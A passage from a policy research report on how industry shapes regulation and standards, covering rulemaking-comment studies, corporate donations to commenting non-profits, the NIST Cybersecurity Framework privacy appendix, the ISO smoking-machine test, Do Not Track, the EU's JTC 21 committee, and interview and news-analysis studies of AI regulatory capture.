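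The figure from *DOCKET* combines two results. In 15.8% of 1,000 pairs, the agency addressed the commenter's concern in its own words. In another 13.8%, a language model classified the final rule as adopting a phrase from the comment that was not in the proposal. A human checker confirmed 80% of these, which would leave about 11% of all pairs. Borrowed wording is better evidence of influence than a shared topic, because an agency that already agreed with the commenter would not have needed the commenter's phrase. It is not conclusive, since several commenters may have used the phrase or taken it from an existing law.

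Agencies are more likely to grant small requests than large ones. *When Will They Listen?* found that comments asking only for clearer language led to a change more than half the time, while comments asking for a different policy did so significantly less often. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to comments on a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy because of them.

According to Tran and colleagues, about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love, who found something similar, argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping control of the policy. If so, a researcher who counted how often an agency named a company would overestimate that company's influence.

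Agencies seem to value information. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents highly valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Comments on financial rules mostly supply information, and few threaten to go to the courts or Congress, according to a study that Fan and Yao cite.

### Mass campaigns

Sending many copies of the same comment does not appear to help much. Balla and colleagues compared 1,049 mass campaigns on 22 major EPA rules from the Obama years with 417 comments from companies and other organisations. They recorded whether each final rule changed how many firms, activities or substances it covered, how strict its levels were, its deadlines, or its reporting duties. Then they checked how many of these changes matched what each commenter had requested.

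EPA's published responses mentioned about 80% of both the organisations' comments and the campaigns, but they mentioned the average organisation's comment 14 times and the average campaign three times. The final rules matched organisations' requests on 42% of the relevant points and campaigns' requests on 26%. Balla and colleagues do not claim that the form of the comment caused this difference. Regulated firms and their allies sent 81% of the organisations' comments, while environmental groups and others who wanted strict rules ran 68% of the campaigns, so it is hard to separate the effect of a comment's form from the effect of who sent it.

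Commenters who wanted stricter rules got less of what they asked for, even under an administration that shared many of their aims. Industry influence may explain this, or EPA may have already put much of what environmental groups wanted into its proposals, leaving them to ask for things it had decided against. A study that measures influence only from the proposal onward can't distinguish between these explanations, because it misses any influence on the proposal itself.

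Campaigns may work through politicians instead. In the chapter *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord examines whether public pressure helps lobbying coalitions get the outcome they want, and concludes that campaigns are most likely to work by attracting members of Congress, since coalitions with more legislators on their side win more often. However, a controversial rule would attract both letters and legislators even if the letters did not draw the legislators in.

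Thousands of individuals wrote about copyright in the Action Plan docket, but the plan left out copyright guidance. They fared much like the mass comment campaigns directed at EPA, though this is only one case, and many of them may not have been part of any campaign.

### Influence before a proposal exists

The studies most relevant to RFIs are about advance notices of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks questions before it has written a rule. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue in *Democratizing Rule Development* that agencies make many of their most important decisions at this stage, when they most need outside information and are most open to alternatives.

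Naughton, Schmid and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*, analysed 36 Department of Transportation rules and almost 500 comments, and interviewed officials. Early commenters strongly influenced the agenda. They affected what later rules contained and helped stop rules they did not want.

*The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee 2012) examines commenters' off-the-record contact with officials about 19 rules from seven transport agencies. Yackee's team sampled 230 comments on the advance notices and surveyed 133 of the commenters by telephone. Of the 126 who said whether they had contacted officials about the rule outside their written comment, 49 had, most often face to face. About half of those 49 thought the contact had at least a moderate effect.

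Coders recorded whether each commenter wanted more regulation than the advance notice had suggested, less, or the same amount. They then recorded which way the agency moved in its proposed rule, or in the notice withdrawing the plan. A commenter counted as successful if the agency moved in the direction the commenter wanted. This happened for 91 of the 133 commenters. Among these 91, 68 wanted less regulation and 23 wanted more.

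The 68 cases alone do not prove that lobbying works. If an agency drops a rule because it has run out of money, everyone who opposed the rule counts as successful, even if nobody read their comments. Comparing commenters with more and less influential private contacts is more informative, and Yackee found that such contacts mattered even after allowing for other kinds of participation. But the survey asked commenters to rate their own influence after they knew the outcome, and those who got what they wanted may have tended to credit their own efforts.

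Yackee also found signs that private contacts helped to get rules withdrawn, though from very few cases. This is the closest the statistical studies come to observing a non-decision, but the sample would not include a rule that a company talked an agency out of before any public notice appeared.

The two transport studies probably count as one body of evidence. Yackee took the 19 rules from a larger project and excluded 17 others because their advance notices were too old for the survey. That makes 36 rules in total, the same number as in the study by Naughton and colleagues, which Yackee co-wrote. The findings also may not extend to other agencies, because an agency that takes the extra step of issuing an advance notice may be unusually willing to listen. From 1995 to 2006, federal agencies began 647 rules with an advance notice and issued 6,146 final rules through notice and comment.

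### Donations and independent voices

Agencies give more weight to a company's claim when organisations with different interests agree with it. Bertrand and colleagues tested whether companies' charitable giving makes such agreement less reliable as evidence. They collected comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016, including 981,232 that appeared to come from organisations, and matched them with donations by the charitable foundations of large American companies.

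A non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given the non-profit money in the preceding year. The comparison allowed for the tendency of some companies and non-profits to be active on the same subjects. The increase is relative, so if a pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of commenting on the same rule without a donation, the chance with one would be less than two in a thousand. Still, for every five comments from companies on rules that the government classed as significant, agencies received three from non-profits with a financial tie to those companies. About half of those non-profit comments came from groups that had received a donation in the same year or the year before.

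The comments also resembled each other more after a donation, even compared with other comments from the same pair. Bertrand and colleagues checked that the resemblance did not come from non-profits using similar words to argue the opposite. When a recent recipient had commented on the same rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule resembled the donor's comment more closely, and the agency was more likely to cite the donor. Judging by Love's evidence, agencies often cite a comment to reject it, so these results may mean only that the company got more attention. Bertrand and colleagues treat extra attention as the least the company gains and argue that the donations may distort policy.

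They offer two explanations. Non-profits may change their position in return for money. In one case they describe, a group of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but began to call the evidence "unclear" after receiving $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation. Or companies may find non-profits that already agree with them and pay for the staff time to say so. The second practice is more innocent, but it still misleads an official who does not know about the donation and takes the comment as independent support. It also makes non-profits with the opposite opinion and no donor less likely to be heard.

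This complicates any count of who supports a proposal. Suppose five companies and five non-profits ask an agency for the same thing. If the companies fund three of the non-profits, only two of the ten commenters are financially independent of the industry. An official can discount a trade association's comment because its members are usually clear from its name, but can't tell from a charity's name who its donors are. The industry codes that Tran and colleagues used to classify commenters in AI dockets don't identify donors either.

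*Hall of Mirrors* does not show how common such ties are in AI dockets. A researcher could check foundations' tax forms for grants to the non-profits that comment to NIST, but would miss some of the money. Bertrand and colleagues could not trace companies' direct donations or large gifts from their executives, so their figures probably understate the links.

### Why agreement does not prove influence

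In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter argued that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could challenge, and evidence that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry tried to bring about this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. A match between a company's comment and a final rule provides only a small part of this evidence.

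An agency may already have held a view before a comment supporting it arrived. According to Balla and colleagues, the head of EPA told the Senate in 2015 that 87.1% of more than one million comments supported the agency's proposed rule on which waters federal law protects. The final rule was in line with most of the comments, but EPA had proposed it before anyone sent them. Similarly, ITI asked in 2021 for a voluntary risk management framework, and NIST made the framework voluntary, but Congress had already instructed it to do so in a law passed the year before.

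Commenters also adjust their requests to what they expect the agency to do. A lobbyist who hears from staff that an agency plans to drop a requirement can ask for that change and appear to have won it. A company may leave out a request that it expects the agency to refuse, which raises its apparent success rate. Officials may also soften a draft because they anticipate how an industry would react, so the industry can have influence even when its comments have no effect.

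Sometimes the comments and the decision share a cause. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission suggested letting internet providers charge for faster delivery, and a flood of comments opposed the idea. The commission reversed its position after President Obama publicly urged it to adopt strict rules. Some researchers believe it gave in to the commenters, but the comments may have influenced the president, the commission or neither.

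A mismatch does not prove a lack of influence either. Yackee observes that groups that like a plan often comment to stop others' comments from changing it. If they succeed, the text stays the same, and a study that counts changes misses their influence. A firm that would be content with a year's delay may also demand that an agency withdraw a rule.

NIST's deletion of the passage on AI systems that pursue wrong goals or deceive people shows how hard it is to meet Carpenter's test for capture. Many safety researchers would say the deletion went against the public interest, although someone could reply that the profile was the wrong place for the subject. But the deletion does not meet the test without evidence that industry asked for it.

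### What carries over to voluntary AI standards

The research on early influence fits AI best. An RFI resembles an advance notice because in both the agency asks questions before it has a text to defend. Officials also lack the same kind of information, which AI companies can supply. However, a transport company that answers an advance notice may be trying to prevent a binding rule. An AI company has less reason to fight guidance it can ignore, unless a law such as the Texas statute gives that guidance legal weight.

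Love's explanation for why agencies cite comments without changing their rules applies poorly to NIST, because it depends on the courts. Levin (2025) explains that for decades judges treated an agency's failure to answer comments as a sign that its rule was arbitrary. NIST faces no comparable pressure over its voluntary guidance, so it has less reason to mention comments it rejects.

NIST is also freer to revise its drafts. Courts often criticize final rules that go beyond the scope of the proposal, so an agency that receives a good idea late may have to turn it down. NIST can rewrite an entire draft of voluntary guidance if a comment persuades it. In this respect, comments to NIST could have more effect than the rulemaking studies suggest.

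The usual measures of success would also need to change, because "more regulation" and "less regulation" are hard to apply to a framework that requires nothing. Tran and colleagues could not test influence in AI dockets because many of the requests had not led to a regulation whose text they could compare with the comments. This research applies even less to private standards committees, because their members vote on the text.

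A researcher could nevertheless adapt Fan and Yao's approach to NIST's generative AI profile by treating each suggested action as a unit. SIIA listed 54 entries that it wanted NIST to refine. If NIST changed or cut these much more often than the other entries in the same draft, that would be better evidence of influence than a general resemblance between SIIA's comment and the final profile. SIIA may still have picked entries that NIST already doubted. But comparing entries within one document would avoid mistaking heavy revision of the whole draft for responsiveness to comments, and human readers could judge whether each change altered NIST's advice to firms.

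Researchers doing such a study would also have to decide how long to keep tracking the text. An agency must usually go through notice and comment again to repeal a binding rule, so a sentence that a commenter gets into one will probably stay there for a while. Voluntary guidance has no such protection, so the White House could tell NIST in 2025 to cut subjects from a framework that many commenters had praised.

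## Earlier standards disputes in which industry shaped what was measured

NIST rarely explains how comments changed its guidance, but it did so for one part of its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. Industry groups had sent NIST a finished replacement for a draft appendix on privacy, and NIST announced it would use their version. The drafts, the comments and NIST's reasons are all public.

### The privacy appendix in the Cybersecurity Framework

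President Obama ordered the voluntary framework in February 2013 to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, protect themselves from cyberattacks. The order also required methods to protect privacy and civil liberties, since a company that defends its network usually has to watch what people do on it. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, some early commenters urged NIST to do more with the Fair Information Practice Principles, a widely used set of rules for handling personal data, and NIST added detail to its draft.

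The result was Appendix B of NIST's *Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework*, released in October 2013. It set out what an organisation should do about personal data in most of the framework's security activities. For example, an organisation was supposed to check whether its policies limited collection to necessary data, and to audit regularly whether it still needed the data it had stored.

The law firm Hogan Lovells convened informal discussions on the subject, and one of its partners, Harriet Pearson, drew on them at a NIST workshop in November. Pearson (2013) filed an alternative text on 5 December in *Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework Comments*. She wrote that it came from discussions among representatives of the car, communications, finance, technology and other industries. Her letter named no companies, but the Internet Commerce Coalition, whose members included Amazon, AT&T and Google,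 told NIST that it and several of its members had worked extensively on the text.

The alternative filled about a page. It consisted mostly of checks that an organisation had certain processes, such as one for reviewing the privacy effects of its monitoring, and it set no limits on the data itself. The coalition considered this an advantage because each organisation could adapt the processes to its own circumstances. It also argued that NIST had taken its approach from rules for government agencies, and that strict limits on data could make networks less safe. For example, analysts may need to see a message's content to find malicious code in it.

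The Direct Marketing Association and four other groups (2013) explained why companies worried about the framework even though it was voluntary. If a firm announced that it had adopted the framework and then kept inaccurate personal data, the Federal Trade Commission could accuse it of breaking its public promise, even if no other law required the data to be accurate. The groups submitted their own version of Pearson's table, which removed the word "privacy" from every row.

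The American Civil Liberties Union and fourteen other groups (2013) defended the appendix. They were willing to let NIST describe it as flexible and mark some references as suitable only for government. But they urged NIST not to settle for processes, because organisations adopt processes to reach an outcome, and the privacy principles define what that outcome should be.

NIST received 202 submissions. It announced on 15 January, in its *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014), that the appendix "did not generate sufficient support through the comments". Many commenters had objected that the appendix did not reflect agreed practice in the private sector and might discourage firms from using the framework. Several had supported the alternative, which NIST planned to include with some additions. NIST published its *Cybersecurity Framework Version 1.0* (2014) on 12 February.

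| Subject | NIST's draft | Industry alternative | Final framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Personally identifiable information in general | Personal information that certain laws already protect, or that the organisation chooses to include | Personal information used in cybersecurity activities |
| Limits on collecting and keeping data | Check that policies set them; audit what is stored | None | One of several principles that organisations "may consider" |
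| Civil liberties | Covered | Left out | Covered, mainly as a duty of government |
| Separate entry on protecting personal data in the main list of security outcomes | Included | Not proposed | Removed |

NIST kept more than the companies had offered. It restored the references to civil liberties, covered more data and left the word "privacy" in the table's rows. But several lines are almost identical to Pearson's, and the new section is where ITI (2013) had suggested putting it, at the end of the main text, just before Appendix A. NIST also dropped entries on protecting intellectual property and eliminating unnecessary assets, both of which ITI had criticised, but kept those on inventorying devices and software, which ITI had called "a near-impossible standard".

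The change affected what an assessor would look for. If a bank recorded everything its employees did online and kept the records for ten years, an assessor using the draft would ask whether the bank needed ten years of records. Under the final version, the bank could satisfy the monitoring item by showing it had a process for privacy reviews, whatever the reviews concluded.

This is much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a comment and a final text, because NIST named the alternative and gave its reasons for using it. It is weaker evidence of capture. Santalesa argued in *Why Privacy Pros Should Embrace NIST's Final Cybersecurity Framework* that the principles would have fitted some industries badly and that the new section gave privacy specialists plenty to do. As a privacy lawyer, Santalesa had reason to welcome that work. IAPP relayed reports that the appendix had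 come late and that companies feared liability after a data breach. A company could have had that fear without wanting to misuse anyone's data. NIST's announcement also gave no figures for "many" or "several", so it doesn't show how far the same companies' views reached NIST through more than one association.

Pearson had suggested leaving contested privacy questions to later versions. Two years later, Mitchell (2016), in *NIST posts first batch of comments on next steps for cyber framework*, reported that the privacy elements were still a problem for commenters. NIST then dealt with privacy in a separate voluntary document. According to Wiley Connect's *NIST Releases Final Privacy Framework*, that work took 15 months and finished in 2020, nearly six years after the appendix disappeared. ITI's 2021 advice to postpone governance in the AI framework could have had a similar effect if NIST had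 taken it.

### The smoking machine

Regulators measure the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke with a machine. Under the ISO method, the machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute, and a laboratory analyses the smoke. Most filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves these holes open, but smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips, and can also take bigger puffs. Adding holes can therefore lower the machine's reading much more than it lowers what a smoker inhales.

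In *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), Bialous and Yach, who both worked for the World Health Organization's anti-tobacco programme, traced the ISO method's origins using internal documents that tobacco companies had released under legal settlements. They argued that the industry had largely determined ISO's tobacco standards through CORESTA, the industry's joint scientific body, and that the ISO method and the similar one used by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both derived from CORESTA's.

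Baker (2014) disputed this in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, a reply first submitted in 2001 to a tobacco research institute's journal. According to Baker, the FTC specified the first standard in 1966 and CORESTA published a similar method in 1969. If those dates are right, the FTC cannot have copied CORESTA's published method, and industry did not invent the test alone.

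But Baker's account supports the claim about ISO. Several countries had developed slightly different methods, which gave tar readings about 10% apart. CORESTA, the industry body, organised extensive comparisons between laboratories, and ISO adopted a common method in 1991. CORESTA did much of the technical work behind the international standard, even though a government agency had introduced the first method of this kind.

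Baker also argued that the test was meant only to compare cigarettes under identical conditions. No two people smoke alike, and the FTC had made the limits of the test clear in 1967. This is a fair defence of the machine as a laboratory instrument, but it does not justify using the readings as health limits, as the European Union does. The EU allows at most 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide per cigarette and prescribes the ISO method for measuring them.

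Dutch campaigners challenged that arrangement in 2018. The national public health institute, RIVM, had tested cigarettes with the filter holes covered and found up to 26 times the official norm for tar, according to DutchNews.nl (2022). The "norm" was presumably each brand's own ISO reading, because 26 times the legal limit of 10 mg would be 260 mg, roughly a third of the weight of the tobacco in a cigarette.

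In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the ISO method was valid and bound manufacturers, but that it did not bind the general public, including health charities, because the EU had never published it in its Official Journal. That November, according to DutchNews.nl, a Rotterdam court held that there was no guarantee that filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands met the limits, and that the European Commission had to come up with a suitable method.

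The dispute went to appeal, and the EU court ruled again on 21 April 2026, according to Génération Sans Tabac's *Cigarette emissions*. Campaigners were unhappy with how the case had gone, and TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* describes the group's hopes for a coming revision of the EU's tobacco directive. It also reports that the Dutch health ministry and product safety authority agree in principle that the prescribed method is inadequate. A government can therefore consider a test inadequate and still have to use it because the law specifies that test.

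CORESTA has kept its role with newer products. It proposed ISO's first standard for generating e-cigarette aerosol in a laboratory and offered its own method as the starting point, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Apples to apples* (2019). A scientist from British American Tobacco led the work.

### Do Not Track

Web companies never agreed on a test in the dispute over Do Not Track, a signal sent by a browser to websites indicating that the user does not want to be tracked. Several browsers began offering it in 2011, but somebody still had to decide what a website should stop doing when it received the signal. That September, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, brought together browser makers, advertisers, academics and privacy advocates to settle that.

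Under W3C's original charter, the group could advance the signal towards a formal standard only once its members also agreed on what obeying it meant. The charter described input from the advertising industry as "essential". Advertisers were in a strong position because they could hold up the signal by rejecting every definition of compliance that would cost them money, though privacy advocates could hold it up too.

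Members of the W3C's Do Not Track working group could not agree, and in the summer of 2013 the group rejected a proposal from the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which runs the advertising industry's own opt-out scheme, judging it less protective than the industry's earlier initiatives. According to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*, the alliance also objected that some browser makers wanted to switch the signal on by default. Advertisers could tolerate a signal that only a few people chose to send, but a default would have covered almost everyone who used the browser.

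Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate and then a Stanford graduate student, left the Do Not Track working group before the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) did. He resigned because the group had no timetable, agreed base text or clear rules for amendments, as AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer To 'Do Not Track' Working Group* reported. The DAA withdrew that September. In its letter, which the Center for Digital Democracy published, the DAA doubted that the group could produce a "workable" solution and announced its own forum.

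W3C then reduced the group's task. Its *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016), which covered the last two years of work, asked for a simple way to express a preference. The group closed in January 2019. It published the signal's specification, Fielding and Singer (2019), *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, only as a note, which does not have the standing of a W3C standard. A University of Oxford page (2020) quotes W3C's explanation that too few browsers, advertisers and other companies planned to support it. Apple removed the setting from Safari in February 2019.

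Researchers could therefore measure whether a browser sent the signal, but they had no definition of compliance that the main companies accepted. Advertisers were only partly responsible for this. According to the Oxford page, many news sites depend on advertising, so they too would have borne some of the cost of an outright ban on tracking. Browser makers also had their own interests, and some competed with advertising companies. But websites were always free to ignore the signal, so the advertisers lost little by leaving.

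### Committees and consortia in numbers

Conflicts like this can slow whole standards bodies. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the technical standards the internet runs on. Between 1993 and 2003, the IETF took increasingly long to produce standards. In Simcoe's model, committee members all benefit from a common standard, but each prefers the version that suits them best, so those with more at stake hold out longer. The IETF data fitted this explanation, linking the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain as the internet became commercial.

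Firms keep selling products while a committee argues, so a company that is happy with existing practice can benefit from delay without winning a vote. The study doesn't show that the slower standards were worse, however, and committees may have spent some of the extra time fixing real faults.

Firms can also prepare their positions outside the standards body. Leiponen's *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008) examined the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes standards for mobile networks. Leiponen followed the same firms over time to compare each firm's record before and after its connections changed. In the working-paper version, Leiponen found that firms contributed significantly more to new 3GPP specifications when they took part in outside technical consortia. Firms that had become central to the committees could influence the standards further by proposing changes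 to them.

*Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012) found a similar pattern in patents, using the membership of 32 wireless consortia from 2000 to 2005. Firms connected through technical consortia were significantly more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents essential to a mobile standard. This suggests that the firms coordinated their inventions as well as their votes.

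Both results have an innocent explanation and a worrying one. When engineers meet often, they learn from each other and write better proposals, but they may also settle the main choices before outsiders see a draft. Neither study measures whether the public was better or worse off. Also, a firm that is about to invest heavily in a standard may, for that reason, both join consortia and write more proposals. The findings still show why an official committee's membership list can understate the influence of firms that also meet elsewhere.

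### The European committee writing AI standards

CEN and CENELEC assigned the writing of standards for the EU's AI Act to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). The committee was set up in 2021 and has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Its choices matter more than most of NIST's because AI systems that meet officially recognised European standards are presumed to comply with the Act.

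Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) is the best-known attempt to count who takes part in AI standards work at CEN and CENELEC. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of 143 members represented corporate interests, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%. CEN and CENELEC published no list of participants, so the group had to identify the members itself.

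If the committee had 300 experts, the count of 143 covered fewer than half of them. About 79 of those counted, or 55%, were corporate. The share for the whole committee could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the other 157 were corporate, to 79%, if all of them were. It is probably closer to 55% than to either extreme, but people who advertise their committee work may be easier to find and more likely to work for companies, which would make 55% too high.

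Membership counts also differ from voting power, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes on European standards. Organisations representing consumers and workers at European level can take part but cannot vote. But much of the influence within a committee comes from drafting, which takes time. ITU reports that civil-society groups, smaller firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part, while staff of large technology companies attend for up to 80 hours a week. The 80-hour figure is hard to take literally for any one person, but the difference in resources is real.

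On 8 January 2025, the European Commission (2025) answered Corporate Europe Observatory's questions about secrecy by pointing to the code of conduct of CEN and CENELEC, which covers transparency and which participants hear about at the start of each meeting. A code of conduct does not tell outsiders who attends, and the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They objected that the Commission had not required the two bodies to publish members' names and interests or ensured a balance between those interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, and the Commission has defended its role in a written reply.

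JTC 21 has made some effort to widen participation through a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews a newsletter that tells outsiders about current work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) published the twelfth edition of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* in December 2025. The newsletter can help a union find the right meeting, but it does not cover the cost of attending.

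The committee was behind schedule at the start of 2026. The Commission had wanted the standards by April 2025, and in November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Simcoe's work suggests that commercial conflict could be one cause of such delays. Another is that the task is new. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) points out that the EU had never before used standards of this kind to implement rules on fundamental rights and fairness. A committee can agree much more easily on how to measure chemicals in a toy than on how much bias a hiring system should be allowed to show.

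### Why standards bodies involve industry anyway

Companies have knowledge that standards bodies need. The Internet Commerce Coalition's practical objection about malicious code came from people who run networks, and CORESTA's laboratories had the machines and staff to find out why readings differed between countries. But an agency can use a company's knowledge without letting the company choose the test, as RIVM did when it covered the filter holes in cigarettes and ran its own measurements. RIVM could do this because cigarettes are sold to the public and a government paid for its laboratory.

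Standards also need organisations to adopt them. The W3C group published a specification for a signal that most websites ignored, so it gave users very little privacy. NIST had reason to worry about the same outcome because its framework was voluntary, but companies have an incentive to exaggerate this danger. Pearson, ITI and the Internet Commerce Coalition all warned that the privacy appendix would discourage organisations from using the framework. NIST could not check whether these warnings were sincere without publishing the appendix and waiting. The argument that companies will ignore a standard they dislike is weaker for JTC 21, because they must obey the AI Act either way.

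Rival firms can also restrain one another when they want different things. In its 2013 comment, ITI worried that infrastructure operators would use the framework's ratings of security practice to push liability onto their suppliers, so the two sides had reason to watch each other's proposals. Browser makers opposed advertisers over Do Not Track. Cigarette makers competed for customers, but those that sold ventilated cigarettes all benefited from a test that left the ventilation holes open. Similarly, competition between AI companies might stop one of them from getting its own benchmark adopted but do nothing to bring about a test that would make all their products look bad.

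### How closely AI evaluation resembles these cases

These disputes are well known partly because industry got much of what it wanted, so they cannot show how often it does. They are more useful for identifying the conditions under which industry might get what it wants in AI testing.

The smoking machine is the closest parallel to AI evaluation. An AI evaluation also fixes artificial conditions, such as a set of questions and a limit on the tools a model may use, and people outside the laboratory will use the model differently. A developer can train a model to do well on a known test without making it equally safe in ordinary use, much as a cigarette maker can add holes to a filter. The risk grows if a law names one test, because that test can be hard to replace, as the Dutch case shows. AI evaluation has not reached that point, since researchers constantly publish new tests and anyone can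 run many of them on models that are open to the public. However, outsiders need a company's permission to test its unreleased models or see records of how it trained them, whereas RIVM needed no such permission from cigarette makers.

Like the privacy appendix, much of NIST's advice on AI also concerns what an organisation should do, such as document a risk or assign somebody to monitor it. A commenter can accept that a risk belongs in such a document and still turn a question about results into one about procedures. Counting topics would miss this change, because "privacy" appears in both versions of the cybersecurity text. In AI, the equivalent would be replacing "measure how often the system wrongly rejects qualified applicants from each group" with "have a process for reviewing fairness".

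Whoever supplies the first complete text also has an advantage, as Pearson and CORESTA did. AI companies and their consortia are well placed to supply that text for AI standards, since they already have internal tests and NIST has committed to "industry-led" standards for agents. A public body with its own draft and laboratory would depend less on them.

Do Not Track is a weaker comparison because it would have cut directly into advertisers' income, whereas AI companies have asked NIST for more testing, which can help them sell their products. AI companies seem unlikely to walk out while test results carry no penalty, but a walkout would become more plausible if a bad result could delay a release or keep a product off the market. Companies would then have more reason to argue over what counts as failing, as the advertisers argued over what counted as tracking.

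## Influence outside the docket: interviews and press analysis

A firm can try to supply the first draft of a standard, or talk an official out of writing one, without filing a public comment. It can ask for a meeting, hire a former colleague of the official, or pay for research that the official will later read. Researchers have studied these channels by interviewing people who work on AI policy and by searching news reports.

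### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The researchers found the experts through relevant employers, published lists, web searches and referrals, and looked for a mix of backgrounds and political views. They interviewed a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, six staff members of American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four people at similar organisations in Europe. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI.

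The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Agenda setting came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy, meaning direct contact with officials, came up in 13. Ten experts named academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence officials. Nine named information management, in which companies withhold facts or release them selectively.

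These figures show how many experts thought a channel important, but not how often companies use it or whether it works. The table probably raised the counts by reminding experts of channels they would not otherwise have thought of. Wei and colleagues also defined agenda setting broadly. Their definition included both influencing which problems officials consider and framing a problem in a way that favours industry, so almost anyone who follows AI policy could think of an example.

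Some of the experts' examples were arguments against regulation in general, such as the claim that rules would make the United States lose an arms race with China. An AI ethics researcher said that companies kept attention on generated text and images and away from policing, surveillance and military uses. The researcher also complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated images as the main test of ethics, when it covers very little of the problem. Other experts pointed to voluntary safety policies, which can become the default model for a law. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

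One expert called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. Trade associations help create that appearance, and two of the European interviewees thought large companies have more control over what associations say.

Only one expert mentioned information overload, the channel closest to Wagner's theory of information capture, pointing to the large number of industry comments on NIST's AI risk management framework. This fits the finding by Tran and colleagues that firms do not overwhelm agencies with citations, though few of these experts would have had to read a docket themselves.

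Most of the experts who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules or none. One feared that lawmakers would put requirements on the companies that deploy general-purpose models but not on those that develop them, a distinction similar to the one ITI asked NIST to draw in 2022. Only three discussed the older theory that large firms want strict rules to keep out competitors.

Experts also worried about rules that stress some goals and neglect others, for example by pursuing safety at the expense of justice. This kind of capture is hard to diagnose because people disagree about the right balance. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. The NIST testing centre focuses on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Someone who cares most about discrimination might see that focus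 as capture, while someone who fears those weapons would call it a sensible priority.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had. The interviews reflect opinion in early 2024, and some of it is now out of date. One expert doubted that AI companies were using regulation against competitors, since the companies had yet to commercialise their products successfully. By June 2026, OpenAI had filed for a stock market listing after a funding round that reportedly valued it at $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

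### A hundred news articles

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of influence in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common categories were influence over knowledge and public debate, and evasion of the law.

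The researchers also found arguments accompanying these mechanisms in 49 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), appeals to the national interest, and competitiveness (12). Companies used much the same arguments in their comments on the 2025 Action Plan. The press study also found that officials repeat them. In eight articles, a government adopted industry's framing and the competitiveness argument also appeared. However, ministers who want economic growth may have reached that argument without industry's influence.

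The choice of articles strongly affected the counts. The researchers drew 25 from a collection that they and their colleagues had built while following the subject, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Officials moving into industry, or people from industry moving into government, appeared in 24% and 5%. Reuters reports on summits seldom mention lobbying, though it is not rare, as most of the experts in the interview study would confirm.

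News counts depend heavily on what journalists find newsworthy. They usually cover a copyright lawsuit but not a routine meeting, which may partly explain why evasion of the law ranks so high. The search terms could also have contributed, because the researchers kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained at least one word from a list that included "antitrust" and the names of eight companies. The list named no trade association, so the study is a poor guide to how much consortia do.

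Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Exact matches are hard to reach with 27 mechanisms to choose from, but another pair of coders could easily have reached a different total from 249.

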